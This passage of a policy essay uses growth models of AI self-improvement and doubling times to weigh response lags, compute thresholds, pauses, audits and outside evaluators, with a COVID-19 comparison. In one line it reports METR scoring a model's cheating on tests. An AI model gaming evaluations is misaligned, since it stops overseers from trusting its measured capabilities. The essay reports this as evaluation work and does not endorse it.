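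This calculation assumes that runs get shorter gradually, in step with progress. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still lasts 100 days and software efficiency doubles about once a month. With typical settings, efficiency became infinite after five months without retraining and after 16 months with it. With retraining and runs that had already fallen to 30 days at the start, this took 10 months. Both calculations assume that developers can complete a smaller run in proportionally less time. That may not be possible where training steps have to happen in sequence, and retraining would then slow progress much more.

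Ord and Forethought agree that training runs can become much shorter and that no real loop will take zero time, so they differ mostly in emphasis. A one-week doubling time depends on whether a complete round can shrink from months to days and still yield a roughly twofold gain.

### Obstacles that lengthen every round

Many things could make a round take longer without stopping acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines two of them. AI systems have learned today's methods well from the millions of explanations and examples people have written. When AI invents a new method, it has to produce this material itself. Developers also get much of their best training data from human experts, who can't provide examples of work better than their own.

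Forethought argues that both problems make every step harder by about the same proportion, perhaps 50%, so each step would still take less time than the one before. Ord's theorem supports this reasoning. If every round in Solomonoff's series took 50% longer, the total would rise from four years to six and growth would still be singular.

The result is different if an obstacle adds a fixed amount of time to each round. One extra week per round would make Solomonoff's series add up to infinity, because there are infinitely many rounds. Producing training data inside a data centre probably gets faster as AI improves, so it is reasonable to assume a proportional delay there. But waiting for a physical experiment, a delivery of chips or a person's approval may take the same time however capable the AI is.

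The need for data could also delay the start of the process. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, says this need will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI must first have data to master research on new models.

### Four phases

Since generation times probably have a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

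1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly the old rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again with a much shorter doubling time.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In a footnote, Ord adds that the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end of the second phase. A curve fitted to the middle of that phase would therefore overestimate the growth that follows.

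For example, suppose that every round doubles capability, the first round takes four months, each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, and no round can take less than a week. For almost 38 months, capability grows exactly as it would without the minimum, by a factor of about 270 million. Over the next two months, it would reach infinity without the minimum, but with it, capability doubles only nine more times. If the ceiling were only 10,000 times the starting level, the fourth phase would begin while a doubling still took more than four weeks, and the third phase would never happen.

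The steady exponential in the third phase also assumes that each round improves capability by a constant factor. Ord finds this plausible but does not derive it. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling. If the factor grew as AI improved, as in the example where capability is squared each round, the doubling time would keep falling. Evidence about how much each round improves capability is therefore as important as evidence about how long each round takes.

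### What a finite record can show

No measurement over a limited period can establish that growth is singular, because both of Ord's conditions concern what happens over infinitely many rounds. The same is true of continuous equations. If dA/dt = A · ln A, growth is super-exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. When A is about 22,000, this equation behaves almost exactly like dA/dt = k · A^1.1, which does. A researcher who measured an exponent of 1.1 at that point could not tell whether it would stay there or fall towards 1. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for singular growth, but recommends also looking at how the exponent is changing and how far generation times could fall.

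World population shows why the mechanism behind growth matters more than how well a curve fits past data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, writing a month before that date, note that the population is still finite. People need many years to grow up and can have only a limited number of children, so a singularity was impossible.

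Even telling acceleration from a steady exponential takes time. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an ideal observer, who knows the initial rate and notices every improvement as it arrives, would need to see. If each improvement is 10%, their approximate formula gives about 29 for a 5% error rate, by which time capability has grown 15-fold. Real observers would need more because they see only occasional model releases and have incomplete records. Within the model, even someone who knew all the parameters could not reduce their percentage error in predicting the remaining time as the singularity approached.

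### Faster progress without an explosion

Ord stresses that a single speed-up could make AI research dangerously fast, even if growth never accelerates again. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old human pace. A doubling time of four months would fall to 12 days. To achieve this, developers would need to shorten a 13-week round to about nine days, or keep its length and raise the gain per round from 1.7-fold to about 180-fold. A one-week doubling time would require a 17-fold speed-up.

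## What happens during a policy's response lag

The response lag is the time between a change in AI capability and the moment a policy responding to it takes effect. It includes the time that governments or companies need to notice the change, decide what to do and carry out the decision. If a capability doubles every T and the lag is L, the capability grows during the lag by a factor of

2^(L/T)

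During a six-month lag, the measure of AI progress grows by a factor of 1.04 if it doubles every ten years, 2.8 if it doubles every four months and about 67 million if it doubles every week. With a ten-year doubling time, the policy applies to almost the same systems it was written for.

Growth during the lag depends only on the ratio of L to T, so halving the doubling time has the same effect as doubling the time an institution takes to respond. To keep that growth to 2.8-fold, a response has to take effect within one and a half doubling times. That is 15 years if the doubling time is ten years, six months if it is four months, and ten and a half days if it is one week.

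Institutions are unlikely to speed up that much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the technological changes of 1925–2025 are compressed into a decade and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If people and institutions didn't speed up too, it would be as if everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day throughout that century. The paper predicts that AI advisers will help with decisions, but that human thought and institutional schedules will still limit the pace.

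Part of the lag can pass before anyone has reliable evidence of a change. METR warned that its tasks were too short for the best models, and more than six months passed before its update with longer ones. At a four-month doubling time, the longest time horizon would have tripled in that time.

### How early a response has to begin

Suppose that a government wants a safeguard in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. If the response begins when the time horizon reaches some trigger level, the horizon will be 2^(L/T) times as long when the safeguard takes effect. The trigger therefore has to satisfy

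trigger level ≤ dangerous level / 2^(L/T)

The table shows the latest possible trigger for a lag of six months.

| Doubling time | Growth during the lag | Latest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.04 times | 161 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 59 hours |
| 1 week | 67 million times | 0.009 seconds |

At a four-month doubling time, the best models would go from the roughly 40 hours reported in November to the 59-hour trigger in a little over two months. If the doubling time were one week, no trigger on this scale would give useful warning, so the safeguard would have to exist beforehand.

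Uncertainty about the present level requires a larger margin. If the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3, the error that ErnestScribbler considered, the trigger falls from 59 hours to 26, which the best models have already passed. Infrequent testing also lowers the trigger. If evaluators test models only every three months, a model can cross the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The worst-case lag is then nine months, which lowers the trigger from 59 hours to 35.

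The longer the lag, the more an error in the doubling time matters. If planners assume seven months and the true figure is 3.6 months, they expect 1.8-fold growth during a six-month lag and get 3.2-fold growth. Over two years, they expect 11-fold growth and get about 100-fold. An error in the level shifts the trigger by the same factor however long the lag is.

The drawback of a large margin is that policymakers must act while the evidence is still weak. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Preparation eases the dilemma, because only work that remains after the trigger counts towards the lag. If parliament has already passed the law and the regulator needs one month to apply it, the trigger can be set at 140 hours instead of 59.

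### The UK's doubling time in March 2020

The early COVID-19 epidemic in the UK is an example of officials misjudging a doubling time. The government took advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). According to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), the group realised on 13 March that its modellers were receiving data five to seven days late. It concluded that the country had more cases than expected and might be further along the epidemic curve. It still expected broadly the same trajectory, so it had corrected its estimate of the number of cases but not of how fast they were growing.

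On 18 March, when the UK had 1,950 confirmed cases, SAGE still considered a doubling time of five to seven days reasonable (*SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020). Two days later, its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, estimated that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days (*Consensus view on Covid-19*, 2020). By 23 March, when the government announced a lockdown, SAGE estimated that the number of intensive-care patients was doubling every three to four days (*SAGE 18 minutes*, 2020).

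Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average before restrictions slowed the spread. The slower estimates were similar to those from the outbreak in China.

*Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (julesandjames, 2023) uses an example to show why the difference between a three-day and a five-day doubling time mattered. Suppose infections take 12 days to appear in the data, and today's data show 100. If infections double every three days, they have doubled four times since then, and the true number is now 1,600. If they double every five days, the true number is about 530 and will not reach 1,600 for another eight days. Changing the estimate from five days to three therefore immediately removed eight days of expected preparation time.

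The revision also meant that restrictions had to be stricter. In the same example, the five-day doubling time corresponds to a reproduction number of 2.4, so each infected person infects 2.4 others on average. Cutting contacts to 40% of normal reduces this to 0.96, and the epidemic shrinks. If the three-day doubling time means a reproduction number of 3.2, the same cut leaves it at 1.28 and the epidemic keeps growing. Contacts would have to fall to 30% of normal to bring the number down to 0.96.

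A second delay came between acting and seeing the result. Pellis and colleagues found that daily confirmed cases in the UK kept growing at the old rate for about nine days after the first national measure, and rose roughly eightfold in that time. They argue that the growth rate and the detection delay are often more useful for deciding when to act than the reproduction number, which contains no unit of time. A reproduction number of 2.2, for example, is compatible with doubling times of both 7.4 and 3.5 days, depending on how soon infected people pass on the virus. The exponent r in models of AI self-improvement also contains no unit of time, so the same value of r is compatible with different doubling times.

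It is harder to establish how much the wrong doubling time delayed the lockdown. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Parliament in July 2020 that SAGE changed its advice because the doubling time was three days instead of six or seven (Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). He thought this had happened on 16 or 18 March. *Patrick Vallance's faulty memory* (julesandjames, 2020) argues that he had the dates wrong, and SAGE's minutes of 18 March support this. But individual scientists were already revising their estimates. Peston's *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak* (2020) reports that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson gave him a new baseline of 4.3 days on 17 March.

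The government had also begun to act before SAGE's estimate changed. It introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March, and SAGE recommended closing schools two days later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames a lack of urgency and too little testing, and does not mention the doubling time. It cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. In a week, infections grow fivefold if they double every three days and 2.2-fold if they double every six, so overestimating the doubling time made waiting look much less harmful than it was.

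Shortening the lag can help even if forecasts don't improve. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* reports a simulated outbreak in which reducing the delay in measuring cases from 14 days to two cut total infections by 80%, with slightly milder restrictions on average.

The comparison with AI has limits. Restrictions can make an epidemic shrink again, but a late AI policy does not make existing models less capable or erase published methods. AI capabilities also double much more slowly. Infections doubled four times in twelve days in March 2020, whereas four doublings of AI capabilities would take 16 months at a doubling time of four months. But AI laws can take years to come into effect.

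### Deadlines in AI law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission received the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. The table converts these intervals, and a later postponement, into doublings.

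| Interval | Length | Doublings at 10 years | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 0.3 | 10 | 171 |
| Entry into force to enforcement for general-purpose models | 24 months | 0.2 | 6 | 104 |
| Proposal to enforcement | 63 months | 0.5 | 16 | 276 |
| Postponement of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 months | 0.1 | 4 | 70 |

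Between proposal and enforcement, a quantity that doubles every ten years would have grown by 44%, and one that doubles every four months would have grown about 60,000-fold. The second figure overstates AI's growth over that period, because the four-month rate is recent. At METR's average since 2019, one doubling every six and a half months, the time horizon would have doubled almost ten times, growing about 860-fold.

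Counting from 2021 also exaggerates the lag for general-purpose models, because legislators added the specific rules for them during the negotiations. Even so, the two years between entry into force and enforcement were long enough for six doublings at the recent rate, or 64-fold growth. In the second of those years, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, companies already had to notify the Commission when developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies signed a code of practice. The law therefore had some effect before the Commission could enforce it, though compliance in that year depended partly on goodwill.

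In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI embedded in products has until 2 August 2028, long enough after the proposal for 22 four-month doublings. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how companies can comply.

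At a four-month doubling time, the 16-month postponement allows 16-fold growth. The effect depends on the kind of rule. The duties for high-risk systems depend on how people use a system, so software that screens job applicants stays covered however capable it becomes. Detailed technical tests are more likely to become outdated, because a committee may write them for today's systems and see them applied to much more capable ones.

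Official dates can also understate the lag. Member states had to designate national authorities by August 2025, and these authorities gained enforcement powers a year later. But Data Protection Report pointed out that enforcement can begin in practice only where a member state has set up its authority.

Some rules in the same amendment take effect faster. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the start of new bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent. That is about four months after the amendment entered into force, or one doubling at the recent rate. A ban on a specific product needs less preparation than a system of standards and inspections.

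The US state of Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. Even from late November 2026, the wait is at least 13 months, long enough for more than three doublings if the doubling time is four months.

### Compute thresholds become outdated

Some laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26. These numbers stay the same while algorithmic efficiency rises. The time until a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 is

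time = ln 10 / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

At the conventional estimate of 3x a year, efficiency takes about two years and one month to improve tenfold. At 60x a year, the upper end of MIRI's estimate for developers catching up with earlier leaders, it takes about seven months. A tenfold improvement would take just over three weeks if efficiency doubled every week, and 33 years if it doubled every ten years.

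Which estimate to use depends on the purpose of the threshold. For a law meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability, whoever trains it, the catch-up figures are more relevant than 3x a year. Even at 3x a year, efficiency would have risen ninefold between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in August 2026 could have matched one that needed almost 10^26 two years earlier and still stayed below the threshold.

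A law that aims to cover only the leading developers has the opposite problem. The compute used in the largest training runs grows 5x a year, so a fixed threshold gradually includes models that are far behind the frontier. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 in two years to follow the frontier, but fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 to follow a fixed capability if efficiency grows 3x a year. Those two thresholds differ by a factor of 225. No fixed number can serve both purposes for long, so a regulator that updates the threshold has to know whether it is meant to follow the frontier or a fixed capability.

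### What a lead is worth

A company's or country's lead over a rival can be measured in time or as a ratio of capabilities. If the follower always reaches the leader's present level four months later, the leader is 2^(4 months/T) times as capable, where T is the doubling time. The leader is then 2% more capable if the doubling time is ten years, twice as capable if it is four months, and about 170,000 times as capable if it is one week.

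A follower with half the leader's capability is one doubling behind, which could be ten years, four months or one week depending on the doubling time. A shorter doubling time therefore makes a lead of a given number of months a larger gap in capability, but it also means that a follower who is behind by a given factor reaches the leader's current level sooner.

Whether the gap stays constant in months or in doublings depends on what holds the follower back. If the follower mainly needs time to copy the leader's methods, the gap in months may be fairly stable. If restrictions on chip exports keep its effective compute at an eighth of the leader's, it stays three doublings behind. The same restriction therefore delays it by 30 years if the doubling time is ten years, by about nine months at today's doubling time of 3.1 months, and by three weeks if the doubling time is one week.

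This assumes that both sides grow at the same rate, which may not last if the leader can use its best models for research before anyone else has them. Suppose the follower is four months behind and both have a four-month doubling time, but the leader's then falls to one month. Four months later, the leader's capabilities have doubled four times and the follower's once. The gap has grown from twofold to 16-fold, and the follower would need another 16 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader has by then.

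A lead measured in months also limits how long the leader can pause alone. If the leader stops completely while the follower continues, a four-month lead lasts four months, whatever the doubling time is.

### What a pause achieves

If AI development stops for a time P during a response lag L, growth before the policy takes effect falls from a factor of 2^(L/T) to 2^((L−P)/T), where T is the doubling time. With a six-month lag and a four-month doubling time, a two-month pause reduces growth from 2.8-fold to twofold.

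In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. With a one-week doubling time, a complete pause of that length would prevent two doublings, or fourfold growth. With a four-month doubling time, it would prevent growth of about 8%, which is too small for current capability tests to detect. With a ten-year doubling time, it would prevent growth of 0.3%.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for an extra year or two to prepare for more advanced AI. With a four-month doubling time, that would allow three to six doublings, or growth by a factor of 8 to 64. With a ten-year doubling time, growth would be 7 to 15%, and with a one-week doubling time, there would be 52 to 104 doublings.

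These figures assume that a pause stops growth completely, but many pauses would only slow it. If developers agreed not to increase the size of their training runs for a year but continued their research on algorithms, effective compute would grow threefold instead of 15-fold. The agreement would prevent 2.3 of the 3.9 doublings expected that year. Pausing a single project may slow growth even less if its researchers and chips move to another.

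The figures also depend on developers not catching up afterwards. If they keep buying chips during the year, their first training run after the agreement ends could be five times as large as the last one before it. Combined with the threefold gain in efficiency, that would immediately return effective compute to its old trend. Only the capabilities expected during the year would arrive late.

A temporary delay can still be useful if the response is ready before growth resumes. Two weeks may be enough for a company to tighten its security. A regulator that needs ten months to hire inspectors and write tests could finish during a one-year pause, even if developers later made up all the lost growth.

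## Choosing policy when the rate is uncertain

Several AI capabilities now double about every four months, but that rate may change during the years a policy adopted today has to work. Policymakers therefore have to plan for several possible rates. Planning only for their average leads to bad policy.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Suppose that a government gives even odds to a doubling time of one week and one of ten years. The average of the two times is five years. The government could equally well average the two growth rates. The fast case then supplies nearly all of the total, and the result is a doubling time of two weeks:

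½ · (ln 2 / 1 week) + ½ · (ln 2 / 522 weeks) ≈ ln 2 / 2 weeks

Both calculations are correct. Averaging the times gives the expected wait for a given number of doublings, while averaging the rates gives the expected number of doublings in a given period. Neither average matches a possible case, because the government has assumed that the doubling time is either one week or ten years.

Suppose that a dangerous capability is three doublings away, that a safeguard against it takes a year to build, and that the doubling time is equally likely to be one week or ten years. The wait is then either three weeks or 30 years. A government that planned for the average wait, about 15 years, might put off the work for a decade, which would be disastrous in the fast case. If it averaged the growth rates instead, it would get a doubling time of about two weeks and a wait of about six weeks. The safeguard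 would then look hopeless, despite the even chance of having 30 years to build it. The government should instead plan for each case separately, by starting on the safeguard and also preparing something cruder that it could use within three weeks.

More realistic odds don't remove the problem. If, for illustration, a doubling time of four months has an 85% chance, ten years has 10% and one week has 5%, the average doubling time is 15 months, but the average rate corresponds to a doubling time of 2.3 months. An unlikely extreme pulls each average away from the most likely doubling time.

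Many decisions don't require precise odds. If a preparation costs C and would prevent damage D in the fast case, it is worth having whenever the probability of that case is above C/D. For an emergency plan that costs €10 million and would prevent €1 billion of damage, the threshold is 1%. An official who puts the probability at 2% and one who puts it at 20% can therefore agree on the plan. They would disagree if the same plan cost €100 million, because the threshold would then be 10%.

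The cases also differ in how soon anyone could recognise them. Over ten weeks, a quantity grows a thousandfold if it doubles every week, by 49% if it doubles every four months and by 1% if it doubles every ten years. No plausible measurement error could hide the thousandfold rise, but growth that fast also leaves the least time to act. Telling a four-month doubling time from a ten-year one could take most of a year.

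### Five instruments at three speeds

| Instrument | Doubling in about a week | In about four months | In about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legislation | too late unless already in force | works for general duties and powers | works, including for technical detail |
| Periodic audits | out of date before the auditors report | needed several times a year | needed every few years |
| Automatic triggers | work only if the response is immediate | useful, with a risk of false alarms | rarely activated |
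| Rules agreed in advance | the main protection | useful if reviewed often | often premature |
| Limits on the rate | most valuable | costly if set below the present pace | no effect |

Legislators who expect slow progress may write rules that are outdated by the time they take effect, while those who rush because they expect fast progress may lock in poor ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the last major international agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A law reduces both risks if it gives a regulator powers and leaves the technical limits to be updated later.

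Audits at fixed dates have a similar weakness. If models double in capability every four months, they grow eightfold between yearly audits, while at a ten-year doubling time each yearly audit repeats nearly the same work. A regulator could instead require an audit each time a developer's effective compute doubles. That would mean about four audits a year at today's rate and one a decade if the doubling time lengthened to ten years. The cost of auditing would adjust to the rate of progress without a new law. But if an audit takes six weeks and the doubling time is one week, the newest systems will be 64 times as capable as the audited ones by the time the auditors finish.

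An automatic trigger commits a government or company to a set response when a measurement crosses a threshold. This saves the time needed to decide, but it makes the measurement contentious. METR's three ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for example, gave time horizons on both sides of a 59-hour trigger, so the rule has to specify the scoring method beforehand. The main drawback is an occasional false alarm if the true rate is slow, but if it is very fast, even a correct alarm is useless unless the response is ready.

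The trigger could also be the doubling time itself. Suppose a regulator gains emergency powers when the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency falls from four months to two. In the simple model of fully automated research on fixed compute, the doubling time would take another 16 months to fall to one week if the returns to research were 1.2, and about six months if they were 1.89. That could be enough time to carry out a prepared plan. But the warning could fail if AI took over research suddenly, or if estimates of the doubling time were as noisy as those based on a few recent models.

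Limits on the rate are the most controversial instrument. Ord lists possible restrictions on AI systems that help to improve AI, including speed limits on capability gains per month, enforced pauses at certain capability levels and bans on particular methods. A speed limit has an unusual advantage when the rate is uncertain, because it would burden developers little unless the danger it addresses appeared. A limit of one doubling every two months, or 41% a month, would have no effect at today's rate or a slower one. At a one-week doubling time, capability would grow 20-fold a month, far above the limit.

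Such a limit would be hard to enforce when growth is close to it. The estimated horizon of a single model can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so a regulator could not distinguish 19% growth from 41% growth over one month. A 20-fold rise would be much easier to detect. The limit would also have to allow for the time since the previous model, because a developer that releases a model every four months makes all its visible progress in a few jumps.

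Tadepalli proposes a more targeted limit for policymakers who want to slow AI down. In his model, self-sustaining acceleration requires returns to efficiency above 1, so a cap that kept them at or below 1 would prevent it, however fast capability improves. Returns would have to fall by only about 6% from his central estimate of 1.07, but by 47% if the true value were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models. At 0.83, the estimate for computer chess, no cut would be necessary. The cap would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because efficiency improvements consist of code and know-how. It could also keep AI more expensive for ordinary users, which would be a real loss if acceleration was never going to happen.

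Broad legal powers, audits spaced by growth and a small set of rules agreed in advance are worth having at all three speeds. They impose little burden if progress is slow and would be hard to create quickly if it is fast. Triggers are worth adding where the measurement is reliable. In theory, a speed limit above the present pace is also worth having at all three speeds, but only if regulators can measure progress and the leading developers in other countries accept the same limit.

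### Preparations that can't wait

One objection to preparing early is that superintelligent AI, if it does what people intend, could solve most later problems itself. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse partly accept this objection in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for new drugs by hand now will make a difference only until that happens. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

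The objection fails when a problem arises before the AI that could solve it. A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. More powerful AI could not fix this afterwards, because the same group would control it. AI also may not much shorten the time it takes to negotiate treaties, replace political leaders or teach officials what they need to know. These preparations have to begin years ahead if the doubling time is four months, and could not start in time if it were one week.

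Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China agreeing that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each side might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one side had developed superintelligence, it would have no reason to sign. It could also break an earlier promise, so the agreement would need some way to be enforced.

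MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches human research effort, doubling every 2.6 months or faster. They do not assume a one-week doubling time. If progress is much slower than they estimate, some preparation will have been premature, and early rules on matters such as the rights of digital beings could reflect poor understanding. This is a reason to start with work that takes a fixed amount of human time and to leave detailed rules for distant technologies until later.

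Governments can also respond faster by removing obstacles to their own use of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that procurement rules and concerns about data privacy could keep officials from using advanced AI at important moments. Removing these obstacles would be useful even if the doubling time were ten years.

### Does slow adoption buy time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument against planning around the speed of AI capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners had to redesign buildings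 and working methods around them.

Policies on retraining or unemployment should follow AI adoption more closely than benchmark results, because the share of American firms using AI is doubling only about every 28 months. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

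The argument from slow adoption is weaker for misuse. A hospital may need years to introduce an AI system safely, but a criminal doesn't need to consult staff, satisfy a regulator or get reliable results every time. The danger can begin when the first capable attacker gains access, long before most people use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defences outside the AI model, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages. This is sensible at any doubling time, but organisations can be slow to adopt defences, just as they can be slow to adopt AI.

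AI companies can also adopt their own systems much faster than other firms can. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, which implies a doubling time of about four weeks. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Both figures measure use and don't show that research became equally more productive. But they make it hard to argue that slow adoption will hold back AI research for decades.

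Some obstacles remain inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that companies have handed over to it, and regulation or slow adoption can leave companies handing over less than AI could do. If progress accelerated only in algorithms and coding, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy, but a government that watched only economic data would miss the acceleration.

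### The dispute over pacing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He points out that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. If this mismatch in speed is the problem, the remedy is to make institutions faster or AI slower.

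Amodei asked for slower progress in another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that it called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The US administration has refused to slow AI down, and the Associated Press reported the same month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" it.

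Part of the case for pacing is that faster research could, as Ord warns, advance AI capabilities more quickly than safety research, deliberation within companies and society's ability to respond. If each new model also brings a larger jump in capability, society loses the chance to learn from the problems that intermediate models would have caused. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change could temporarily increase the power of political elites, who could use it to capture institutions.

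Slowing down also has drawbacks. It would delay medical advances and higher incomes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes. Restraint by one country may also help whichever rival takes the most risks. That is a strong objection to one country slowing down alone, but a weaker one to an agreement whose members can check one another's compliance. Developing ways to check compliance takes time, which is a reason to begin before anyone has agreed to a limit.

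The doubling time affects how much supporters and opponents of pacing AI have at stake. If AI doubles in capability every ten years, institutions already have time to respond, and slowing it further would mostly delay the benefits. If it doubles every week, people can make few of the important decisions unless something slows it down. If it doubles every four months, an extra year is valuable only if governments and companies use it for work they could not otherwise finish. Supporters should therefore say how they would use the extra time, and opponents should say what rate, if any, would change their minds.

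Political positions can also shift after a single event. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration reacted to Claude Mythos despite its earlier hands-off approach, which they see as a sign that political barriers could limit acceleration. Governments may adopt restrictions quickly in a crisis, and those restrictions are likely to be better designed if officials have worked out the details beforehand.

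### Data that would reveal the rate

Better measurement is useful whichever side is right about pacing. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outsiders have almost no data on how much companies spend running AI models for research. Even staff numbers are hard to interpret, because companies report total employees without separating out researchers.

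Estimates of the returns to research depend on how research spending is divided. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute all grow threefold a year, which gives returns of 1. Now suppose that running coding models accounts for 5% of research spending and grows 100-fold in six months. If efficiency still grows threefold a year, the returns fall to 0.73, and AI would have to raise research effort by 21% per ECI point instead of 15% to sustain acceleration. If the spending share is 1%, the returns fall only to 0.93. A company could use its accounts to check which share is closer to the truth.

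Some of the missing information would require experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to find out how easily one can replace the other. Since this is expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. The answers would be rough, but companies could collect them every few months to show whether the bottleneck was changing.

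Ord proposes that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This would show whether the feedback loop is getting shorter, which can't be seen from release dates. A useful report would say when training began, when it ended and when researchers started using the new model. It would also include the gain from each generation, because the doubling time depends on both the generation time and the gain.

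The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the most useful number to know in Tadepalli's simulations, where it accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about self-sustaining acceleration. The growth of research staff accounts for 11% and the growth of the time horizon for almost none. Horizon growth matters so little because his capability condition usually holds across the plausible range of growth rates, whereas his central estimate for efficiency is close to the threshold. The horizon's doubling time still matters for other decisions, such as when to prepare for AI that can do a month's work. His model also leaves out experimental compute, so his results don't show that knowing the growth rate of efficiency is more important than knowing how far a shortage of experiments limits progress.

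Companies may object that these figures would help their competitors, but a growth rate reveals less than an absolute level. A company can report that its efficiency doubled in eight months without revealing its methods or how efficient its models are. It could give more sensitive details to a regulator and publish them later, but a delay that seems short today would be much too long if the doubling time fell to a few weeks.

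### Who checks the companies' figures?

Publishing more data helps only if people can trust it. A company that wants investment has a reason to exaggerate how much AI speeds up its research, while one that faces a regulatory trigger has a reason to understate it. Even honest figures can be impossible to check. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its research on AI models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only the overall shares, so he could not use the task data in his calculations.

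Outside evaluators could examine such records without making them public. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are a precedent, but Anthropic made redactions, so readers still had to rely on METR's judgement. To be credible, evaluators need access to the original data and the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval. They also need funding and future access that do not depend on pleasing the company.

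Evaluators could test algorithmic efficiency directly by asking a developer to train models to the same level of performance using its current methods and those of a year earlier. The test should cover several model sizes, because efficiency gains can depend on scale. This would fill a gap that Cunningham and colleagues identify, though the largest comparisons would be expensive. Generation times would cost less to verify, since evaluators could compare the reported dates with records of when the chips were running.

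Even a thorough study can come too late if the rate changes. At a one-week doubling time, capabilities would grow about 2,000-fold during an 11-week evaluation. Evaluators who work inside a company year-round can report a speed-up as it happens, which is the main advantage of Amodei's proposal over occasional visits.
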